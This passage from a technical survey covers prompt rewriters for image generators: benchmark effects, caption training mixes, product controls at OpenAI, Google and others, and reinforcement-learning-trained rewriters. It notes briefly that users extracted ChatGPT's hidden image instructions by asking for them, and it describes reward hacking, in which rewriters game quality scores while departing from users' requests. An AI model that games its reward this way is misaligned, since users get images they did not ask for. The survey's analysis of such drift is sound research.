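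These raters saw the full expanded prompt as the caption, so the test measured *p(x|c)*, the generator's part of the formula, and left out the rewriter. If a user had typed "a dog" and GPT-4 had made it a golden retriever, a rater following the instructions would prefer a golden retriever to a poodle, though the user might have been happy with either or have wanted the poodle. For a separate question about style, raters saw no caption and chose the image people would rather get from such a tool, so their answers couldn't reveal departures from the request either. Testing whether users get what they meant requires an experiment with people who have their own intentions.

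### Newer generators with and without a rewriter

Chen and colleagues' comparison of image systems includes scores for Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, with and without its official rewriter:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Without rewriter | With rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects and their attributes | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GenEval2 (geometric mean) | Combinations of objects and attributes | 33.8 | 52.8 |
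| WISE | World knowledge | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CoReBench | Composition and reasoning | 58.9 | 74.7 |
| DPG-Bench | Long, dense prompts | 88.32 | 87.20 |

The rewriter made little difference on GenEval, where Qwen-Image was already good, and a large difference on WISE and CoReBench, whose prompts require knowledge or inference. The score fell slightly on DPG-Bench, whose prompts are already long. For this generator, the benefit seems to come mostly from the knowledge and reasoning the rewriter adds, and longer prompts alone seem to offer little further gain.

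On GenEval2, the arithmetic mean rose only from 80.8 to 82.4, while the geometric mean, which drops sharply when any one component scores close to zero, rose by 19 points. So the rewriter seems to have helped mainly by preventing outright failures.

These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because the scores with the rewriter on GenEval2, CoReBench and DPG-Bench come from a later version of Qwen-Image. Improvements in the generator may account for some of the gains, and the change of version could also explain the slight loss on DPG-Bench.

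BAGEL, a model that can write out its reasoning before it draws, shows a broadly similar pattern. With reasoning on, its WISE score rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and its GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.88. Its CoReBench score rose by only about 3 points, however, so a text step before drawing doesn't always help with hard compositions.

Published scores can also mix results from rewritten and original prompts. Zeng and colleagues note that some earlier projects rewrote prompts for certain benchmarks but not for others. For their own final model, they used a single rewriting instruction throughout. If a leaderboard doesn't record which models used a rewriter, its rankings may partly reflect differences between the rewriters.

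### Training on captions of mixed length

Developers can also reduce the mismatch by including short captions in the training data. Zeng and colleagues varied the share of long captions and tested each generator on GenEval in three ways:

| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
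| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Training on a mix of captions made the generator less dependent on a rewriter, though every generator still did best with rewritten prompts. The generator trained on 60% long captions scored 0.73 on rewritten prompts, the same as the one trained on 100% long captions, and it scored more than twice as high on the original prompts.

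Training only on long captions is fine if the rewriter is always on. If users can switch it off, the 60% mix looks like the better choice, though these results come from one benchmark and from generators trained on a single image collection, ImageNet-22K.

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes a more even mix. When an image has both an original and a generated caption, training uses the generated one 80% of the time. It then picks the short, medium or long version with equal probability, so each appears about 27% of the time.

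### Structured captions that make a rewriter necessary

Other developers instead train on captions that hardly any user would write. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues, 2025) describes FIBO, an image generator from Bria AI. Its training captions are written in JSON, a text format with labeled fields, and average 1,160 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 produced them for 120 million images.

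Each caption lists up to five prominent objects with their location, relative size, color, texture and orientation. For people, it also includes pose, expression, clothing, gender and skin tone. Other fields cover the background, light direction, camera angle and lens focal length. The researchers don't expect users to write all this, so they have a vision-language model (one that processes both images and text) expand a short request into a full caption.

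Some researchers argue that ordinary synthetic captions, like alt text, leave out whatever the captioner treats as unimportant. If every caption covers the same fields, the generator is more likely to learn to follow each field.

In a small-scale test, training on structured captions gave an FID of 19.01, compared with 34.04 for short captions (lower is better). The captions differed in both length and structure, so this test can't isolate the effect of structure. In a more closely matched test, Chen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen-Image and its rewriter on structured prompts and another on prose, with the same images and training budget. The structured version scored 72.5 on GenEval2's geometric mean and 85.2 on CoReBench, compared with 56.2 and 76.1 for the prose version. The structured prompts still contained more information, such as coordinates for each object, so the gain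 doesn't come from the labels alone.

Structured prompts also make the rewriter's decisions easier to find and change. Bria AI returns the expanded prompt with the image. A user can then ask for one change, such as a brown owl, and get a revised prompt and a new image. Gutflaish and colleagues report that changing one field usually affects only the matching part of the image. In the dog example, the dog's description would include the breed, and the user could replace it there. But few people are likely to check a thousand words for other choices they might dislike.

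It makes little sense to test a generator like FIBO without a rewriter, so the useful comparison is between rewriters. On a version of PRISM-Bench, which scores both prompt following and attractiveness, FIBO averaged 84.9 with Gemini 2.5 expanding the prompts and 83.6 with a much smaller open model that the team had fine-tuned for the job.

Fine-tuning seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues asked a large language model to fill in their structured form without fine-tuning it first, it produced valid prompts with too little visual detail, and the images often looked too simple. They also acknowledge that the extra step makes users wait longer.

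Chen and colleagues trained their final generator on a mixture of prose and structured prompts at several levels of detail, so that it could accept different kinds of input. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a narrower use of structured captions, for images such as flowcharts and relation graphs, whose many connections are hard to describe clearly in prose.

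## How current products rewrite prompts and what users can see or switch off

The simplest rewriter is a general language model with written instructions. The developer puts the instructions and a few worked examples in front of the user prompt, and the model's reply becomes the expanded prompt. The model needs no extra training, because the instructions describe the task and the examples show what an answer should look like. A developer who dislikes the results can edit the instructions and try again the same day. (Some developers do train a rewriter specially, using the images that result from its prompts.)

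### The instructions OpenAI published in 2023

Betker and colleagues printed the full instructions they gave GPT-4. They cast it as one of a team of bots, with a partner that draws whatever it describes, and asked it to make people's short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive". The main rules were:

- Write one image description per request.
- Use between 15 and 80 words, because the system ignores any extra ones.
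- When the user asks for a change, rework the whole earlier description instead of just making it longer.
- When the user wants a new image, ignore the earlier conversation.

The rule about changes matters because the generator never receives the conversation. In one worked example, the user asks for "a man holding a sword". The 40-word sample answer describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a sword that glows blue. The user then asks for red light. In the new description, "blue" becomes "red", the "soft" glow becomes "warm", and everything else stays the same. If GPT-4 had instead added the request to the end, the prompt would have contained both colors, with no indication that the user no longer wanted blue.

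The examples also show GPT-4 that it should invent many details. A request for a frog playing dominoes gains an elderly raccoon as an opponent, a green tablecloth, a jacket and jeans for the frog, and a forest around them. Apart from the word limit, no rule restricts what GPT-4 may add, and none requires it to keep the details the user gave. The man with the sword, for instance, becomes a "figure", though the pronouns still show that he is male.

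Both example scenes are set in forests, and so is a sample image in the opening lines. Language models tend to imitate their examples, so this may have made GPT-4 choose forests more often.

### The longer instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT

ChatGPT seems to have used a much longer text. Users obtained it by asking ChatGPT for its instructions, and the AI news site The Decoder published it in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI had not confirmed the text at the time.

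The extracted text is probably genuine. ChatGPT gave the same wording to different accounts, which would be unlikely if it were inventing the rules, and the rule about reworking earlier descriptions appears in almost the same words in OpenAI's published version. Urman and colleagues later found that DALL-E 3 translated every non-English prompt into English, as the text requires, though they used OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software calls a model) and not ChatGPT. The text shows only what ChatGPT was using when people extracted it, and OpenAI could have changed it since.

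| | Published instructions | Instructions extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of descriptions | One | Four by default, as varied as possible, and never more than four |
| Length | 15 to 80 words | A paragraph of more than three sentences |
| Language | No rule | Translate into English |
| Type of image | No rule | State it first, and usually make at least one or two of the four images photos |
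| Shape of image | No rule | Choose square, wide or tall |
| Changes to an earlier image | Rework the whole description | Rework the whole description and reuse the earlier seed |

(The seed is a number that determines the random noise a generator starts from, so reusing it helps the new image resemble the old one.)

Four different descriptions could restore some of the variety that a single long prompt removes, but part of that variety came from the rule about photos. A user who wanted four drawings but didn't say so would probably get a photo or two.

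The extracted text also required ChatGPT to maintain the intent of the original prompt and not change the number of people in it. The published text lacks these protections for the user. Other rules in the extracted text conflicted with them. ChatGPT had to replace the name of any artist active in the last 100 years with three adjectives, a movement or era, and a medium, so it could refer to Van Gogh but not to Picasso. It also had to disguise references to real people and state each person's descent and gender.

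Two of the instructions seem to conflict. ChatGPT must summarize its prompts after making the images, but it must not list or refer to the descriptions before or afterwards. OpenAI may only have wanted to stop ChatGPT from repeating four long paragraphs. But if ChatGPT followed the second instruction, users couldn't learn from its reply what it had added to their requests.

Microsoft also sold access to DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service. Developers could not disable or customize the rewriting there, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, but they could read the result. For "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", the API returned a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, the water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. These details fit Seattle, but a developer who wanted a gray morning instead of a sunset would have had to specify it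 in the prompt.

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on March 4, 2026. OpenAI planned to retire it on May 12, according to *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (The Next Web).

### How OpenAI's current image tool rewrites a request

In OpenAI's current system, a general language model still does the rewriting, but the developer chooses which one. OpenAI's image generation guide describes the process for the Responses API, its interface for conversations and tasks with several steps:

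1. The user's message goes to the main language model, for example GPT-6.2 Astra.
2. That model decides whether to call the image tool, and whether to make a new picture or edit one already in the conversation.
3. It revises the prompt "for improved performance".
4. An image model such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst makes the picture.
5. The API returns the image along with the expanded prompt, in a field named `revised_prompt`.

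OpenAI's sample request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The expanded prompt keeps the cat, the hug and the otter, and adds the following:

- The otter is wearing the scarf. In the request, the cat could have been using the scarf to hug the otter, or wearing it.
- Both animals are cute and friendly.
- The style is warm and heartwarming.

The scarf is a useful clarification, and most people would probably read the request the same way. The style is a matter of taste, since a user might have wanted a scientific illustration or a bleak oil painting. But the expansion is more restrained than those from 2023, with no invented background and only 26 words, about half as many as GPT-4's version of the scarecrow sentence.

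This sample comes from a manual, and real expansions can add much more. When Urman and colleagues asked in Finnish for a lawyer in Finland, without mentioning an illustration or a street, OpenAI's system returned a description of a "stylized illustration" in a modern digital art style, with a briefcase, a document folder and a snowy street.

The researchers chose GPT-5.4 nano as the rewriter to save money, and a different model might have behaved differently, so two apps with the same image model can add different details to the same request. Translation seems to have become less predictable. GPT-5.4 nano left 52.6% of its expanded prompts in a language other than English, and the share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the language, country and topic. DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 always returned English.

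Developers can force the main model to call the image tool and can specify whether the tool should generate an image or edit one. OpenAI's separate guide to the tool recommends using words like "draw" and "edit" in requests and avoiding "combine" and "merge". Neither guide describes a setting that turns off prompt revision.

### Requests that go straight to the image model

Developers can bypass the main language model by using OpenAI's Image API, which sends a prompt to the image model directly. OpenAI describes automatic revision and the `revised_prompt` field only for the image generation tool in the Responses API, so it isn't clear whether it also rewrites prompts sent through the Image API.

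OpenAI's pricing is weak evidence that no separate language model is involved in ordinary direct requests. Developers who use the Responses API pay for the main model's tokens on top of the cost of the image, and OpenAI lists no similar charge for direct requests, but it could run a small rewriter without billing for it. DALL-E 3 did rewrite direct requests, as Microsoft's Seattle example shows. Microsoft told developers that if a model on its service returned no `revised_prompt`, prompt transformation wasn't available for that model, but OpenAI makes no such promise about its own API.

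In one case, OpenAI does acknowledge adding text. When a developer supplies a mask, which marks the part of an image to edit, OpenAI sends the image model "additional instructions" along with the prompt. The guide doesn't give their wording.

Skipping the rewriter probably hurts results less now than it did with DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* tells developers that short prompts, descriptive paragraphs, lists of tags and JSON-like structures can all express the same intent, and recommends whichever is easiest to read and update. A generator that depended on long captions would not be so flexible. But OpenAI gives no measurements, so we don't know how much image quality still varies with format.

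The image model can also interpret a prompt by itself. One example prompt in the guide asks for a realistic crowd scene in Bethel, New York, on August 16, 1969, the place and date of the Woodstock festival, but doesn't name the festival. OpenAI says the model can infer the context and advises developers to check the clothing, staging and surroundings for historical accuracy.

### Google's optional rewriter for Imagen

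Google gave developers more control over rewriting in Imagen, its earlier family of image generators. According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model expanded prompts by default, but developers could turn this off by setting the `enhancePrompt` parameter to false. Google warned that turning it off might affect image quality and how closely the images matched the prompt.

Google's example is a request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter wrote a separate description for each picture, but the two share most of their details. Both include a crisp white shirt, a bow tie, a blue, green and yellow background, and light that casts strong shadows. One describes a tailored tuxedo, and the other describes a "dapper suit" with a black jacket.

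In a 2025 version of *Use prompt rewriter*, Google warned that Imagen 4 Fast, a quicker model, could produce undesirable results when a developer used rewriting with a complex prompt. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that image generators can do worse when prompts are too long.

Google's API returned the expanded prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Google doesn't say whether the rewriter also changed longer prompts. If it did, the users who gave the most detail couldn't check whether the rewriter had kept it.

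Google's cloud console had a better arrangement, in which a user could type a prompt, click "Help me write" and get an expanded version in an editable box. Nothing went to the generator until the user inserted the text and clicked "Generate", so someone who didn't want the bow tie could delete it before paying for a picture. This takes extra time, but it lets the user approve the additions before the image is made, whereas a field in an API response shows them only afterward.

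Google has since deprecated all Imagen models. It told developers to move to its Gemini image models, also called Nano Banana, and set August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Imagen (*Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*).

### Rewriters that are off until someone turns them on

Some services rewrite prompts only when the developer requests it. Venice, which offers image models through an API, describes one such option in *Prompt enhancement*. A separate language model rewrites the prompt, which can add about 30 seconds before the image model starts. For edits, the language model examines the input image first, so its description can reflect what the image already contains.

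Venice returns the expanded prompt in a labeled part of the response, and includes that label only if the rewriter changed the prompt. If the rewriting fails, Venice sends the original prompt to the image model. A developer can therefore always tell which text produced the picture. This seems easy for other companies to copy.

People who run an open generator on their own computers have the most control, because the rewriter is a separate program that they can replace or leave out. Alibaba's Qwen-Image works with or without its official rewriter, but FIBO needs a rewriter of some kind.

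### When the image model plans before it draws

Rewriting is no longer the only step that interprets a request. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 with a thinking mode, which OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) describes as adding reasoning and tools, including live web search, to image generation. The company says that this can turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". (OpenAI also trained this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones.)

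The Next Web reports that thinking mode can produce up to eight images with consistent characters and objects, and can check its own output. Only paying subscribers could use it at launch. Everyone else got instant mode, which has the same improvements in text and layout but no web search.

Web search allows a system to add facts as well as plausible details. Images 2.0's built-in knowledge ends in December 2025, so to draw a poster for a later event it has to look up the details or guess them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) can search too. In *When AI image generators can research, reason and render text*, dantaylorwatt describes asking it for a billboard advertising the next Ashes Test, a cricket match between England and Australia, with the date, the UK start time and a headline that reflected the result of the previous match. The request contained none of this information,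 so the model looked up the result.

An expansion that adds a fact, such as a match date, is more useful than one that adds a visual detail, such as a bow tie on a raccoon. But it needs more checking, because the fact can be wrong and not just unwanted.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI's thinking mode writes an expanded prompt for a separate generator or passes its plan on in some other form. OpenAI declined to describe the architecture of Images 2.0, according to The Next Web.

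OpenAI announced Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, with new controls for developers. One of them, called complexity, sets how much the image model plans before it renders the picture. OpenAI offers three levels:

- The low setting may be enough for small edits, for instance replacing a background or a sign.
- The higher settings may help with images that contain a lot of text, a complicated layout or objects that relate to one another, but they can also take longer and "introduce unwanted changes".

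The complexity setting can be low, medium or high, and defaults to high. None of these levels turns planning off completely. A separate quality setting controls the rendering. To show how the complexity levels differ, OpenAI generated paper-cut football scenes from one prompt at all three levels, and suggests comparing the trophy, the uniforms and the position of a sign that reads "CHAMPIONS".

OpenAI doesn't say how often unwanted changes occur, or whether they come from additions to the request or mistakes in carrying it out. The warning still matters for anyone who uses the Image API to avoid rewriting. Even if no language model revises the prompt, the image model plans at the highest level unless the developer sets a lower one, and OpenAI documents no field that returns the plan.

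In *Gemini 3 Pro Image*, Google calls the model a "reasoning-driven engine". The Russian edition of Google's migration guide, *Как перейти с Imagen на модель Gemini Nano Banana*, recommends Nano Banana 2.1 as a replacement for both the fast and standard versions of Imagen 4, with the thinking level set to minimal when replacing the fast version and high when replacing the standard one. A setting for how much the model plans thus partly replaces the choice between separate models.

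### Who can see the expanded prompt, and who can refuse it

The products differ in both respects:

| Product | When it rewrites or plans | What people can see | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Azure (retired) | Always | Expanded prompt, through the API | Not possible |
| OpenAI's image tool in the Responses API | Whenever the main model calls the tool | Expanded prompt, through the API | No documented setting |
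| GPT-Image-2.6 through the Image API | The image model plans; OpenAI doesn't say whether it also rewrites | No documented record of the plan | Set complexity to low, which reduces planning |
| Imagen 4 (deprecated) | By default | Expanded prompt, through the API for prompts under 30 words, or in an editable box in the console | Set `enhancePrompt` to false |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | The model reasons first | A summary of its reasoning | No documented setting |
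| Venice | Only on request | Expanded prompt, through the API | Leave it off |

The entry for Gemini relies partly on users' reports. dantaylorwatt found a "Show thinking" button that displays a summary of the model's reasoning, including its research into the cricket result. Developers can also request the model's thoughts through the API, but one reported on Google's forum, in *Unable to check thoughts with gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, that this failed when requesting an image without any text. A summary is also less informative than an expanded prompt because it may leave out details that affected the picture.

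Most of this information reaches only developers. Urman and colleagues found that commercial APIs revealed revised prompts but the web interfaces didn't, and that ordinary users typically couldn't turn off the rewriting. The editable box in Google's cloud console is an exception, but it mainly helps people who already use a developer's tool. When a company builds an app on one of these APIs, it receives the expanded prompt and decides whether to show it to users.

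Even developers don't get a complete record. If a system refuses a request, it returns no expanded prompt, so Urman and colleagues couldn't examine how it had rewritten the prompts it then blocked. When a language model rewrites a prompt and an image model then plans from it, `revised_prompt` shows the rewritten prompt but not the image model's planning.

Companies can also withdraw access to rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to study xAI, which makes the Grok models and also rewrites image prompts. Around March 2026, before they could collect any data, xAI's API began returning an empty string instead of the revised prompt, although the rewriting continued. Their study therefore covers only OpenAI and Google.

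Users who can't turn rewriting off can try to limit it with instructions in the prompt. In its prompting guide, OpenAI suggests adding "Do not add new elements or text" when turning a sketch into a realistic image, to avoid creative reinterpretation. For edits, it recommends naming the one thing to change and listing what must stay the same. Such instructions are less reliable than a switch because a language model may not follow them. In the instructions extracted from ChatGPT, OpenAI apparently told the model to disguise the names of real people even if the user asked it not to change the prompt.

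Another option is to ask the user for the missing details. With Images 2.5, OpenAI added templates to ChatGPT for popular formats such as posters and merchandise, where users can fill in the information, design elements and style they want. This takes more effort than typing a short prompt, but the details come from the person who wants the picture. Users can also include their prompt when they share an image, so that others can adapt it. OpenAI describes these as prompts people have used, which suggests that the shared text is the user's own wording and not the expanded version.

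The products are changing faster than researchers can study them. Urman and colleagues collected data from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. By the time they published in September, the planned shutdown dates for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 had passed, and OpenAI had scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 to shut down on December 1.

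## Rewriters trained on the images they produce

A rewriter that has learned only from text can write a fluent description that the generator renders badly, because its training rewards likely sentences even when they describe something that can't exist or that the generator can't draw. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a glass of water turned upside down", which a text-only rewriter may expand into a description of water suspended in mid-air. In another example, the prompt described an aquarium the size of a coffee table, and after a text-only rewrite the generator drew a coffee table too.

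Proofreading would probably not catch the second error, because "the size of a coffee table" is a normal way to state a size. The problem appears only when a particular generator draws a coffee table in response. A rewriter that only follows written instructions gets no feedback about this, so researchers have trained rewriters on the images generated from their rewritten prompts.

### The training loop

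Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the better ones more probable:

1. Take a user prompt from a training set.
2. Have the rewriter produce several different expanded prompts for it.
3. Have the generator make one or more images from each expanded prompt. The generator itself doesn't change.
4. Score each image, mainly on how well it matches the user prompt. This score is the reward.
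5. Adjust the rewriter so that expanded prompts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.
6. Repeat with the next user prompt.

For step 5, several recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same user prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

If four expanded prompts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their values of *A* are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. *A* depends only on how the scores compare within the group, so the rewriter can learn from a hard prompt even if every attempt scores badly.

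A rewriter can learn from its results without changing its parameters. *PEvolve* (2026) keeps all the models fixed, collects written rewriting rules from the results, and retrieves those rules for later requests.

Step 4 has to score the image against the user prompt, because if it used the expanded prompt, the rewriter could raise its reward by describing something easier to draw.

### How a reward for quality can drift from the request

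A simple reward adds a score for match, *M*, to a weighted score for visual quality, *Q*:

$$R(u,x)=M(u,x)+w\,Q(x)$$

Here *u* is the user prompt, *x* is the image and *w* is the weight on quality. Suppose a user asks for a pencil sketch of a cat asleep under a chair. One expanded prompt produces that sketch, which scores 0.9 for match and 0.5 for quality. Another produces a glossy oil painting of a cat on a velvet armchair, which scores 0.6 for match and 0.9 for quality.

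| Weight on quality | Reward for the sketch | Reward for the painting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.275 | 1.275 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

With a weight of 1, training makes the painting more probable, and it does the same for every other prompt with a similar trade-off. The rewriter may end up turning most requests into glossy paintings while its average reward keeps rising.

A sensible weight doesn't remove the problem, because the scores are imperfect. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in the reward to score highly while doing poorly at the true goal. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a generator's score on an automatic measure of human preference kept rising during training, but its images became badly oversaturated at around step 160. A rewriter could produce a milder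 version of this by asking for vivid colors in every prompt.

### Promptist, an early version

*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) describes Promptist, a rewriter from Microsoft Research that wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion. It was a version of GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They collected 90,000 hand-engineered prompts from the website Lexica and made four simpler versions of each, to stand in for what an ordinary user might type. For example, one simpler version of "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv" was "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail". They then trained GPT-2 to turn the simpler versions back into the originals.

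They then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R=Q(x_c)-Q(x_u)+\min\bigl(20\,\mathrm{CLIP}(u,x_c)-5.6,\;0\bigr)-0.2\,\log\frac{\pi(c\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(c\mid u)}$$

The first two terms give the gain in the image's attractiveness, according to an automatic predictor, when the generator receives the expanded prompt *c* instead of the user prompt *u*. The next term penalizes images with a low CLIP score, on a scale where 0.28 is a good match. The last term penalizes expanded prompts that the rewriter has become much more likely to produce than it was just after fine-tuning, which keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

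An image that scores 0.28 or more on CLIP gets no penalty, and one that scores 0.26 has 0.4 subtracted from its reward. On prompts from real users, Promptist raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, while the CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The reward therefore rose even though the images matched the requests slightly less well. The drop happened during fine-tuning, which lowered the CLIP score to 0.25, and the score recovered a little during reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 relevant enough, and hand-engineered prompts also scored 0.26.

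But an average CLIP score can hide changes that matter to a user. Promptist expanded "The roof is wet from the rain" with terms including "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration", which would not suit someone who wanted a photograph. The researchers acknowledge a bias towards artwork, which they trace to the artist names in the Lexica prompts. They also found that overly long rewrites sometimes gave "aesthetically pleasing but misleading results", especially for very short inputs. To counter this, they varied the maximum length at random between 15 and 75 tokens during training.

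### Measuring the drift

*BeautifulPrompt* (2023) describes a similar rewriter, also fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning. Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, compared it with Promptist and with their own system, StruPO. They split each user prompt into objects and relations, such as a tiger wearing a gold crown, and used automatic detectors to check how many appeared in the images. These are the results for 2,000 Lexica prompts:

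| Rewriter | Gain in aesthetic score | Objects found | Relations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed style words added to the prompt | 0.53 | 89.50% | 59.63% |
| Promptist | 0.48 | 89.55% | 61.25% |
| BeautifulPrompt | 0.57 | 85.70% | 39.85% |
| StruPO | 0.63 | 91.84% | 69.64% |
| StruPO without its reward for objects and relations | 0.68 | 89.19% | 61.08% |

BeautifulPrompt's images contained most of the requested objects but a third fewer of the requested relations than images made by adding fixed style words to the prompt. Promptist did not cause this loss, but its images were no more attractive than those made with the fixed style words.

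The last two rows are the most direct evidence of reward drift. When Ye and colleagues removed the reward for objects and relations, the images became slightly more attractive but scored more than 8 points lower on relations. The remaining reward included a CLIP score, which evidently did little to prevent this drop.

StruPO also limits the rewriter to deleting, reordering and inserting words in the original prompt. When the team allowed free rewriting but kept the same reward, the average of the object and relation scores fell from 80.74 to 73.68, a larger drop than when they removed the special reward. Limiting the edits therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing a good reward. StruPO has an advantage on these measures because its training used the same kind of detectors, but a separate Gemini judge also ranked it first, at 82.4 compared with 79.5 for Promptist.

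### PromptEnhancer and its 24-point reward

*PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewriter developed at Tencent that writes out its reasoning before it produces the expanded prompt. It lists the requested elements, works out anything the user stated indirectly and notes details such as negations. In one example, the request mentions the capital and national flower of China and rules out trees, so the rewriter identifies Beijing and the peony and notes that the background must have no trees.

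To create training examples, the team had a captioner write short descriptions of real images to simulate user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote several expanded prompts for each, along with the reasoning. Automatic filtering removed expansions that had changed or lost part of the request, and annotators chose among the rest by looking at the resulting images. This left 485,119 examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model.

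Gemini wrote the reasoning in these examples after the expanded prompts already existed. It received both the user prompt and the expanded prompt, and had to write a line of thought that led from one to the other without revealing the answer. The rewriter may still benefit from imitating this reasoning, but it doesn't show how Gemini arrived at the expanded prompt.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the rewriter produced eight candidate rewrites for each of about 50,000 new prompts, and the generator, HunyuanImage 2.1, generated images from them. A reward model called AlignEvaluator then compared each image with the user's prompt. It had been trained on images scored on 24 criteria, including counting, materials, facial expressions, negation and the position of text. The reward has no separate term for beauty, which avoids much of the drift in the cat example, though some criteria also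 require well-formed hands and bodies.

However, AlignEvaluator was trained on images paired with expanded prompts, while the loop used it to score images against user prompts. The team doesn't report how well its scoring works on these shorter prompts.

Wang and colleagues assembled 6,687 test prompts, 3,000 in English and 3,687 in Chinese. The rewriter raised average accuracy across the 24 points by 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy improved on 20 of them, stayed the same on two and fell slightly on two.

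| What the prompt tests | Example | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance in shape | A lake shaped like a guitar | +17.3 |
| Impossible scenes | A girl hanging from a huge dandelion above the clouds | +17.2 |
| Counting | Four dogs | +15.0 |
| Pronouns | A ball breaks a table "because it was made of metal" | +13.9 |
| Artistic style | Galloping horses in Chinese ink wash | +0.9 |
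| Position of text | A title at the bottom of a poster | −0.7 |
| Interaction without contact | Einstein looking at Hawking | −0.9 |

Gains are largest on prompts that need interpretation, which fits the earlier evidence that rewriters help by adding knowledge and reasoning. The English prompts averaged around 500 characters, so many were already detailed, and added length is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

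The test uses the same 24 points as the reward, which favors the rewriter. It also compares the finished system only with having no rewriter, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating Gemini.

### Finding the errors in a rendered draft

Liu and colleagues use images differently. Their system, FaithRewriter, doesn't reduce each image to a score during training. A model that can process both images and text examines the picture and explains what went wrong, and the corrections become training examples:

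1. A language model writes an expanded prompt from the user prompt, without seeing any image.
2. A generator draws it.
3. The multimodal model checks whether the image clearly violates the user prompt. If it doesn't, the system discards the example.
4. If it does, the model identifies the visible error and the words that caused it, and then corrects those words. It must not remove objects, change attributes or add unrelated details.
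5. The generator draws the corrected prompt.
6. A judge checks that the new image fixes the error, keeps everything in the user prompt and has no new errors. The system keeps the example only if it passes all three checks.

The researchers found clear errors in 55–65% of the first images. The generator would probably have made some of these errors without a rewrite, so the figure overstates how often rewriting causes them. About 35–45% of the original candidates passed all the checks, so a training set of 10,000 examples required 22,000 to 28,000 candidates.

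Each surviving example contains a flawed expanded prompt and a corrected one. The team first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small text-only rewriter to imitate the corrected prompts. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor one answer over another without training a separate reward model:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c^+\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^+\mid u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(c^-\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^-\mid u)}\right)$$

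Here $c^+$ is the corrected prompt and $c^-$ is the flawed one. π is the probability the rewriter being trained gives a text, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before DPO began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much changes in probability count.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss *L* is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the corrected prompt and halves that of the flawed one. With β at 0.1, as in this study, the loss falls to about 0.63. Further training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two ratios.

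DPO compares flawed prompts with their corrected versions. Both are long and fluent, so the main difference between them is whether the picture came out right. If DPO instead compared corrected prompts with the original user prompts, the rewriter could learn only that longer texts are better.

To test FaithRewriter, the researchers wrote detailed prompts with ten questions about each image. This table shows the scores when Gemini judged images from Qwen-Image, using three language models as the rewriter:

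| Prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Hunyuan 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts, unchanged | 62.12 | 62.12 | 62.12 |
| Rewritten without special training | 55.00 | 64.18 | 59.73 |
| Rewritten after fine-tuning on text-only rewrites | 59.12 | 66.37 | 68.78 |
| Rewritten by FaithRewriter | 63.27 | 70.83 | 74.80 |

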